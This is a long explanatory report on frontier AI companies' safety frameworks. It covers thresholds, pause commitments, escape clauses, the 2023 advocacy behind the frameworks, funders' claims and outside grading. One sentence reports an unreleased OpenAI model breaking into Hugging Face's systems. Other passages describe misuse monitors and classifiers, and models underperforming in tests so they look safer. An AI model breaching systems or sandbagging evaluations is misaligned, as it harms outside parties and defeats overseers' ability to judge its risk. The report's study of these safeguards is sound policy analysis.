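# Does Getting AI Companies to Adopt Safety Frameworks Count as a Success for Advocacy?

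## What is a safety framework, and why would a funder count its adoption as success?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe dangers it will test its models for, which findings will oblige it to act, and what it will then do. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, wrote their own frameworks and at first published them voluntarily. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

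Philanthropic funders paid for some of the advocacy behind these documents. When a company publishes one, the funders have something to show for their money, and it is not obvious how much that something is worth. The main dates are these:

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework, marked "beta" (the date comes from AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents).
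- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, here called the Seoul commitments, and so promise to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI replaces its framework with a second version, which it presents in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of the RSP, a complete rewrite.
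- 8 July 2026: version 3.4 of the RSP takes effect. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

### How a framework works, from threat to safeguard

Help with biological weapons is one of the threats that companies' frameworks cover most often, and it illustrates how a framework works. In rough outline, the "threat model" (the feared course of events) starts with someone who has a little scientific training and wants to make and release a known pathogen. The published instructions are incomplete or hard to follow, but an AI model supplies the missing know-how and corrects the person's mistakes.

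The company then has to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model should trigger stronger safeguards. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold once it can significantly help people with about an undergraduate science education make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's similar threshold, called "High", is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools available a month earlier, every model would appear to add only a little, and the total could rise a long way without any single model crossing the threshold.

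Anthropic has also set a higher threshold, for novel weapons. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so relevant specialists in the world, and could produce something at least as bad as COVID-19.

The company then tests the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use stand-ins that each cover part of the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models from 2025, METR lists three: trials measuring how much access to the model helps novices, tests of whether the model can automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. The testers must also get the model to perform at its best, because a model that refuses or underperforms in the test will look safer than it is in the hands of someone who has found a way around the refusals. METR found a commitment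 to do this in seven of the twelve frameworks.

No test score is the same thing as the threshold, so someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's first RSP relied on tests specified in advance. Since version 2.0 (October 2024), the company has instead required an argument that a model is still far enough from the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, makes recommendations on safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

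A company partly decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. This became clear in November 2026 over a different threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have seen the ability in a current model.

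If the company decides that its model has crossed the biological threshold, an if-then commitment applies. This is a promise that named safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, and the set for this threshold is ASL-3. ASL-3 has to protect against people who misuse the model through the ordinary product and people who steal it.

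Against misuse, Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from October 2024 with four layers:

- Access controls decide who gets which version, so that a vetted partner can work under looser filters than the general public.
- Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous material, score both the user's request and the answer. They score the answer while the model is still producing it, so that the system can intervene partway through.
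- Slower monitors go over the traffic afterwards. A cheap model might skim everything and pass whatever looks suspicious to a stronger one.
- A response team looks for new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and patches them.

The same plan guards against theft by requiring several people to authorise any access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and by planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

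### What happens when the safeguards are not ready

An if-then commitment has little force unless the company also says what it will do if the required safeguards aren't ready in time. The strict option is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready. Of the twelve frameworks METR examined, as worded in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

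Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, OpenAI could keep training it but would not release it while the classifiers still failed to block some of that help. The company also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a higher threshold, "Critical", whether or not it plans a release. For biology, Critical means a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can carry out the whole engineering process without a person once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

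In August 2026, OpenAI halted some work after concluding that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that many tasks involving Astra would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. The framework was only part of the cause. OpenAI also gave as a reason that another of its unreleased models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

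Many people worry that if one company pauses, a less careful rival will carry on. Escape clauses address this worry by letting a company relax its safeguards if competitors proceed without similar ones. These clauses can be narrow or wide, and Anthropic's RSP has contained both kinds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. The original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in an ordinary year in the industry. Anthropic said that in that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

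Version 3.0 removed the general pause commitment. Anthropic now promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the basic biological threshold, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to delay development in some situations that depend on competitors, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it remains free to pause in others.

### Why funders need milestones

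A funder of malaria nets can compare deaths in villages with and without nets. A funder trying to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic can't make a similar comparison, because such a pandemic has never happened and there is only one world to observe. A year without one looks the same whether the safeguards at AI companies are excellent or worthless, and if the work fails, the evidence may be the pandemic itself.

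The funder still has to decide next year whether to renew the grant. So it writes down a theory of change, the chain of steps by which it expects the money to produce the final result, and looks for milestones along it, meaning intermediate results that it can observe and count as progress. For safety frameworks the chain runs as follows:

grant → advocacy → publication → content → adherence → changed conduct → lower risk

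The grant pays people who argue for frameworks, draft model terms and put pressure on companies. A company then publishes a framework with terms definite enough to follow. The company adheres to it, meaning that it does what the framework, as worded at the time, committed it to do. In doing so, it does something it would not otherwise have done, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

Publication is an attractive milestone because anyone can see which company published a framework and when. But it is an early step toward reducing risk, and any later step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A company can publish a page about biological weapons without defining what level of help would be dangerous. It can define that level, then release a model that exceeds it before the classifiers are finished. It can install excellent classifiers that it would have installed anyway, for fear of scandal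 or lawsuits. Or it can do everything it promised, solely because it promised, while a rival releases an equally capable model without classifiers and the would-be attacker uses that one. Anthropic makes this last point in its current RSP, arguing that the overall risk depends on what all developers do.

Four links remain between publication and lower risk. As an illustration, if each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the previous one held, the chance that publication leads to lower risk is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. If each link has a 90 per cent chance, the result is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 6 per cent. On the day of publication, the funder has no evidence about which of these figures is closest to the truth.

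The chain is a simplification, and it may understate the value of publication. A framework can do good even if the company that wrote it ignores it, because competitors may copy it or legislators may borrow from it. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The chain may also overstate the effect of advocacy, since a company might have published without it. Funders call the part of a result that would not have happened without them their counterfactual credit, and for publication it could be anything from nearly all to nothing.

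### Five things "adoption" can mean

People who say a company has "adopted" a safety framework may mean any of five things, and much of the disagreement about whether the advocacy worked comes from these different meanings.

The least demanding form of adoption is a signed pledge. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Signatories promised to write a framework, so a company could sign without having one. A company can also publish a framework before it signs. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and cited its Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023, five months before the pledge.

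"Adoption" can also mean a published document. Against the twenty signatures, METR counted twelve of these at the end of 2025.

A stricter standard is a document with specific terms, and judging whether a framework meets it requires reading the text. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, but even a framework with thresholds may not commit the company to using them. xAI's, for example, covers thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Safeguards can be vague too. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's reading of the 2025 version, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking than before about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the company generally doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. In the biological case, a reader would want to know how often a determined novice can get past the classifiers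 before OpenAI considers the risk insufficiently minimised. Without a stated limit, it is hard to see what would count as breaking the promise.

A funder could also count it as success when a company obeys the terms of its framework. To check this, an observer needs the wording in force at the time (Anthropic's RSP has had nine versions in under three years) and usually some knowledge of what happened inside the company. Anthropic promises a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so a company could pass it with dangerous models on the market.

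In the most demanding sense, adoption means that a company keeps its framework's terms in force even when they are burdensome to follow. While a model falls well short of every threshold, its developer can keep an if-then commitment by running the tests and adding no new safeguards. That was the usual situation in the early years, and OpenAI says it published its framework well before models approached their present abilities. The commitment becomes harder to keep once a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards are late and a competitor is about to release something similar. The burden can be heavy even without a halt. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

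A company can also rewrite a term before it becomes hard to keep, so that it never has to break it. A funder therefore has to watch both the framework's text and the company's conduct for a long time. For example, OpenAI first placed a model at its Critical level on 1 September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*, more than two and a half years after it had first published a framework.

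## Who pushed for safety frameworks, and what did they say adoption would achieve?

The campaign for safety frameworks began with a handful of people, several of whom had ties to the funders, the companies or both. The central figure was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023, while he was its co-chief executive, he took three months' leave to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2023) wrote in its newsletter that he would research possible standards that, "if adopted, could prevent labs from deploying dangerous AI systems". By July he had left the chief executive's job to work on AI risk full-time, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) by Alexander Berger, who became sole chief executive.

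Karnofsky worked with ARC Evals, which was then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became METR. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers should respond to dangerous test results, OpenAI let the team examine GPT-4 before release, and the team also tested Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2. The team concluded that the versions it tested did not have the dangerous abilities it was looking for. But nobody had settled what a developer should do if a later model did have them. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that, in that case, all frontier developers should stop certain work together. Karnofsky and ARC Evals wanted a step that one company could take by itself, deciding in advance which results would make it stop and which protections would let it carry on. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he worked with METR "to develop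 and pitch the basic idea".

Advocates were pitching safety frameworks before they argued for them publicly. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's first RSP. By then METR had been consulting "several parties", and a British cabinet minister and a California state senator were already talking about responsible scaling. METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

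Karnofsky disclosed at the time that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. About a year after Anthropic adopted its RSP, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and led the work on version 3.0, which dropped the general pause commitment. Evan Hubinger, another prominent advocate, disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft the first RSP. The people best placed to explain what frameworks were for therefore had reasons to think well of them. Their writing from 2023 is better evidence of their aims than their recollections in 2026.

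### Who paid for the work

It is hard to trace much money to the campaign itself. The largest published sum for METR came a year later. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation, had brought together about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. Canary is a joint effort with the research institute RAND to build and run tests for dangerous abilities. METR now describes this as its first "institutional-scale" funding, which suggests it was a small operation when the first frameworks came out. The money paid for testing, which frameworks depend on, rather than for persuading companies to write them.

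METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, without giving amounts. It doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but says it has many more donors than those it lists. Ajeya Cotra, who managed grants for technical AI safety research at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, has since joined METR.

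Coefficient Giving has funded related work on a larger scale. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put its spending on better tests for AI agents at roughly $25 million. He reported that governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to measure whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The funder does not describe either grant as funding to promote frameworks.

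METR also relied on the companies it hoped to influence. Its head, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that developers gave it free access to their models. At the time, it would also take donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It has since stopped taking money from employees of frontier developers.

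### The case for adoption in 2023

METR claimed that widespread adoption of good policies would "significantly reduce risks of an AI catastrophe" compared with business as usual. It added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and were not meant to replace regulation. METR wrote that caveat partly in response to criticism. It revised the paragraph on 26 October, a month after publication, because readers worried that it seemed to offer responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a good substitute for regulation. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum copy, appears to preserve the earlier wording, in which METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and did not follow this with any warning about voluntary commitments.

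METR expected the adoption of safety frameworks to help in several ways. A company that wrote one would have to go beyond general caution and name the model abilities it could not yet handle safely. It would then have to build the missing protections if it wanted to keep making its models more capable. The frameworks could also appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only where tests found danger. They would also give the world practice for later rules under which governments required such tests and restricted models that failed them.

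METR also described the order in which it hoped this would happen. Within a few months, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong first policy. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the companies learned to carry them out. Eventually, more than one company would have a policy tested in practice, and regulators could borrow those companies' methods and hire their people. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, so METR got its second adopter roughly on schedule, if the early documents count as reasonably strong.

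A good policy, in METR's view, had five parts:

- Limits: the test results that would make further scaling unsafe, or possibly unsafe.
- Protections: the measures that the company needed in order to contain the risk up to those limits.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs in time.
- Response: a readiness to pause if a model passed the limits and the company could not improve its protections quickly.
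- Accountability: ways for others to check that the company was keeping its commitments, and safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR thought a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause for the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction or automate AI research.

METR also suggested an escape clause with strict conditions. A company could keep scaling if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted the other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that "their scaling is no longer safe". It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits that applied to every developer, including itself.

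That autumn, Karnofsky put the chance of ending up with a world run by misaligned AI (roughly, AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend) at between 10 and 90 per cent, if such systems arrived soon and on the existing course. He wrote that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one, covering some countries or some kinds of research while others raced ahead. He thought conditional policies could win over people who did not share his fears, and he expected well-designed regulation to come more easily once those people had agreed that certain findings would justify a pause. He also said that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

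Hubinger described a longer chain of events, in which companies would promise to stop scaling when their models reached set levels of ability and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would then turn those promises into law. By the time a model might be able to take over from humans, researchers would be able to judge whether it was safe by examining its inner workings, and the law would block any developer whose model could not pass that test. Hubinger thought it was best to ask companies early, because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought governments can easily deal with the last fifth of an industry once the rest has signed up to a standard.

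### What the critics said

Many objections came from people at least as worried about AI as the advocates were. They feared that governments would treat frameworks as sufficient and regulate less, or would simply copy the companies' terms into law. Karnofsky acknowledged this risk but argued that if political support for regulation turned out to be strong, the companies' policies would serve as a minimum, and if it turned out to be weak, industry standards with conditional pauses would be better than standards without them.

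Critics also worried about the timing. Britain was about to host the first AI safety summit, and they thought ministers who wanted something to show the public might settle for a weak industry scheme when they could have accepted a stronger one. Karnofsky has since written that the prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak" when RSPs appeared. This strengthens the objection, because advocates were using up a rare period of political attention, but it doesn't show that a stricter proposal would have passed.

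Critics also disliked where the policies put the burden of proof. Under an RSP, a company could continue development until its tests found danger. Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which had called for a pause, wanted developers to show outsiders that a larger model was safe before building it. They argued that a company deciding for itself when to end a pause faces the same competitive pressure as one deciding whether to start one.

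Hubinger had written that careful work could make tests of dangerous abilities reliable. One critic replied that new techniques for getting more out of a model arrive often and unpredictably, so a model that passes a test today may do much better next year with better tools. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly, though he thought a company could handle the problem by restricting who used its strongest models. The critic's objection has held up fairly well. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the science of evaluation could not yet settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, although its difficulty was in interpreting its results, while the critic had feared that the tests would miss dangerous abilities.

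Some critics thought the policies would bind nobody. They complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers, as its policy implied it one day would. He says he also told them that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Karnofsky now agrees that Anthropic had no plausible way to reach that level of security in the time it was likely to have, short of pausing or something close to it.

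### The goals as retold in 2026

When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, both Karnofsky and the company explained the original policy's purpose. Karnofsky lists three goals. Frameworks were meant to serve as a "forcing function", a public target that makes a company hurry to build safeguards. They were also meant to test practices that governments might later require, and to increase agreement and common knowledge about AI's risks and the possible remedies. He says a substantial voluntary pause in AI development without regulation behind it was not a core goal.

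Anthropic describes four mechanisms:

- An internal forcing function. The policy would turn safeguards into requirements for training and launching new models, so that a fast-growing organisation would take them seriously.
- A race to the top. Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform legislation.
- More consensus about risks. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would have evidence with which to urge other companies and governments to act.
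- Looking to the future. Some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, but by then, Anthropic hoped, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

Anthropic thinks its policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. It also says that the hoped-for consensus mostly failed to form and that governments moved slowly.

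These accounts match the 2023 texts most closely on regulation. METR, Karnofsky and Hubinger all wrote in 2023 that company policies should lead to binding rules, and METR used the word "testbed". The accounts match less closely on the forcing function. Karnofsky now says that it never depended on ironclad commitments, because a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. In 2023, METR described a stricter mechanism, in which a company that failed to build the protections had to stop scaling. The first hope for consensus was also more demanding, since Karnofsky originally wanted wide agreement that certain conditions would justify a pause, not just common knowledge about risks.

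Karnofsky's claim about a voluntary pause is the most contentious. METR's original post contained an escape clause, and Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that RSPs alone were not enough, both of which support his claim. But METR also listed readiness to pause as one of the five parts of a good policy, and wrote that, if the tests were accurate enough, "we should expect to halt AI development" wherever dangerous abilities appeared. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that companies with these policies would stop development when such abilities appeared.

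The same argument came up in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Habryka said Karnofsky had been consistent over the years. Another commenter disagreed, quoting Karnofsky's 2023 hope for a broad consensus on conditional pausing. Karnofsky replied that the passage went on from consensus to regulation, which would have been strange to stress if he had been counting on companies to pause by themselves.

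Habryka accepted this as a defence of Karnofsky but not of Anthropic. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment, and had not presented it as conditional on rivals adopting similar policies. Hubinger answered that the policy had stated its pause conditions clearly, and that his own case for RSPs had always depended heavily on regulation following. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. Karnofsky had already conceded in his post that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that.

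The texts support what Karnofsky says about his own aims better than what he says about the campaign as a whole. A funder that had backed the plan as he now describes it lost little when Anthropic gave up the general pause commitment, but one that had relied on METR's five parts, or on what Anthropic's staff were telling people, lost something it had reason to expect.

Karnofsky thinks METR's escape clause rested on a mistaken expectation that a company would cross a recognisable line early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to convince governments that the danger was real. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position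 has no emergency to announce, and Karnofsky expects that if it announced one anyway, people would dismiss it as a false alarm.

METR's description of its own purpose has also changed. In the same discussion, Barnes wrote that METR exists to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, by independently measuring how dangerous models are, and that it aims "to explain not persuade". She thought that this had stayed fairly constant, but said she wouldn't be surprised if she had once emphasized conditional commitments more. METR argued at length for companies to adopt such commitments in a 2023 post, which suggests that she had.

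### What the funders have claimed

Open Philanthropy has not listed safety frameworks among the successes it reports in its annual reviews and letters, even though its co-founder helped invent the idea.

The review of 2023 came out in March 2024, three months after OpenAI's first framework. In it, Berger wrote that the organisation's early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks and to "early steps to reduce them". His examples were a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers, the British summit, the US executive order on AI and a dialogue between American and Chinese scientists. He reported that Karnofsky had left to work on AI safety, but did not mention the policies Karnofsky had been promoting.

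A year later, Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing" and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways that fed the backlash. He listed "effective industry self-governance" among the things that Open Philanthropy supported, without naming a result. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their models were approaching risk thresholds for help with biological weapons. Those thresholds came from the companies' safety frameworks, but Berger cited the warnings only as a sign of growing risk, not as an early benefit of the frameworks.

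Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) came out about two weeks after Anthropic dropped the general pause commitment. In it, Berger credits the organisation's animal-welfare grants with winning corporate commitments, so he is evidently willing to count a company's promise as a result. For AI, he claims the organisation "jumpstarted the field" and supported researchers and groups that went on to do important work. He also writes that the organisation has no single theory of change for making AI go well.

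Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It calls these figures a proxy and says the real goal is progress on the problems themselves, but it doesn't say how many frameworks would count as progress or how good they would have to be.

The silence about frameworks has several possible explanations. Karnofsky did some of the work while on leave, and his marriage would have made it awkward for Open Philanthropy to celebrate a policy at Anthropic. Berger may also doubt that the frameworks achieved much, or that his organisation caused them. His published writing does not show which explanation is correct.

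No funder appears to have published criteria for success in advance. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's grantmaking staff make and track predictions about the core outcomes of the grants they approve, but he gives no examples. If any of those predictions concerned safety frameworks, they would be the best evidence of what the funder expected. The closest thing to a public standard came from an advocate, METR, which wrote that adopting an RSP should ideally be a "strong and reliable signal" of how likely a developer was to recognise when further scaling had become too dangerous, and to react appropriately. METR did not say how anyone would measure that, or by when.

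## Which companies published a framework, and how do outside graders rate them?

The funders did not define success in advance, but in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 the companies listed what a framework should contain and set a date for publishing it. Anyone can check the published frameworks against that list, and several outside groups have also graded them.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

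Signatories had until the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". The full text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Its central promises are these:

- Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release.
- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them, explain how it chose those thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
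- Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
- Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it will not develop or release the model at all.

The last promise is a strict pause commitment. It covers development as well as release, and it has no escape clause for a company whose competitors carry on. METR's model policy had one, so on this point the signatories went further than METR had asked eight months earlier.

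The pledge was otherwise loose. Each company would choose its own thresholds and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who should be able to do so. They could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons. The pledge was voluntary and set no penalty for breaking it.

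The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (a research centre in Abu Dhabi), xAI and Zhipu AI (a Chinese company now called Z.ai). Four more joined later: the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, and the American companies Magic and NVIDIA. The UK government (2024) last added names to its page for the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

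### Who published, and who did not

In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, counted four companies with a framework. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, all of them Seoul signatories. The documents differ a good deal in the dangers they cover:

| Company | Framework, as of December 2025 | Main dangers covered |
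|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
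| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; self-replicating models; biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattacks |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |
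| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |

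Cohere's document shows how loosely the word "framework" can apply. It mostly covers everyday harm from business software, and it explicitly leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because Cohere considers the research on those dangers too immature.

METR's tally also shows which documents contained the core elements of the Seoul promise: thresholds, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. Ten months after the deadline, only six of the twenty signatories had a document with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, Magic had none for halting release, and Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. This count is generous because METR recorded only whether an element was present, not how firm it was. Anthropic has since dropped its general pause commitment.

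Of the other eight signatories, IBM and Samsung had published other documents, which METR did not count as frameworks. The remaining six had published nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Sources that report twenty adopters are counting every company that signed.

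A company may have a framework that it has not published. Mistral, for example, may have one because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework would not meet the Seoul commitment, however.

xAI met the deadline with a draft. It promised a final version within three months, which meant by about 10 May 2025, but did not release one until 20 August. In July, between the two dates, it released its Grok 4 model. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them, and that xAI removed them from the final version. METR nevertheless counts the final version among the nine frameworks with capability thresholds, so careful readers can disagree even about whether a threshold is there.

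The number of companies with a published framework appears not to have changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found published frameworks at five of the nine companies it examined: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published, although both had joined a separate Chinese set of safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues revised their study after February 2026 and still listed the same six signatories without a framework. Twelve remains the best figure, although the evidence on the smaller companies is older than the evidence on the large ones.

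Companies that had already published frameworks have kept updating or adding to them. Google DeepMind and Meta both issued new versions in April 2026, and Meta renamed its document the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Anthropic now maintains both the RSP and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it first published in December 2025 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. The compliance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, while the RSP covers far more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human survival.

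California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so a developer that publishes its first one now may just be obeying the law. A new framework is therefore weaker evidence that persuasion worked than OpenAI's was in 2023.

### How the graders work

Three nonprofits have graded the frameworks' contents, each against a different standard.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to give the sixteen original signatories letter grades for how well they had kept their promise. The tracker was online by the first day of the Paris summit, and the Midas Project publicised the findings on 19 February. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment, and six received an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. The Midas Project also found vague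 thresholds at companies outside that group, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the serious dangers that safety experts had warned about.

SaferAI, a French organisation, set a much higher standard. Stelling and colleagues, who did the study there, drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, and each area makes up a quarter of the total:

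- risk identification: how the company finds out what could go wrong
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and how it measures that
- risk treatment: what safeguards it will use
- risk governance: who decides, and who checks the decision

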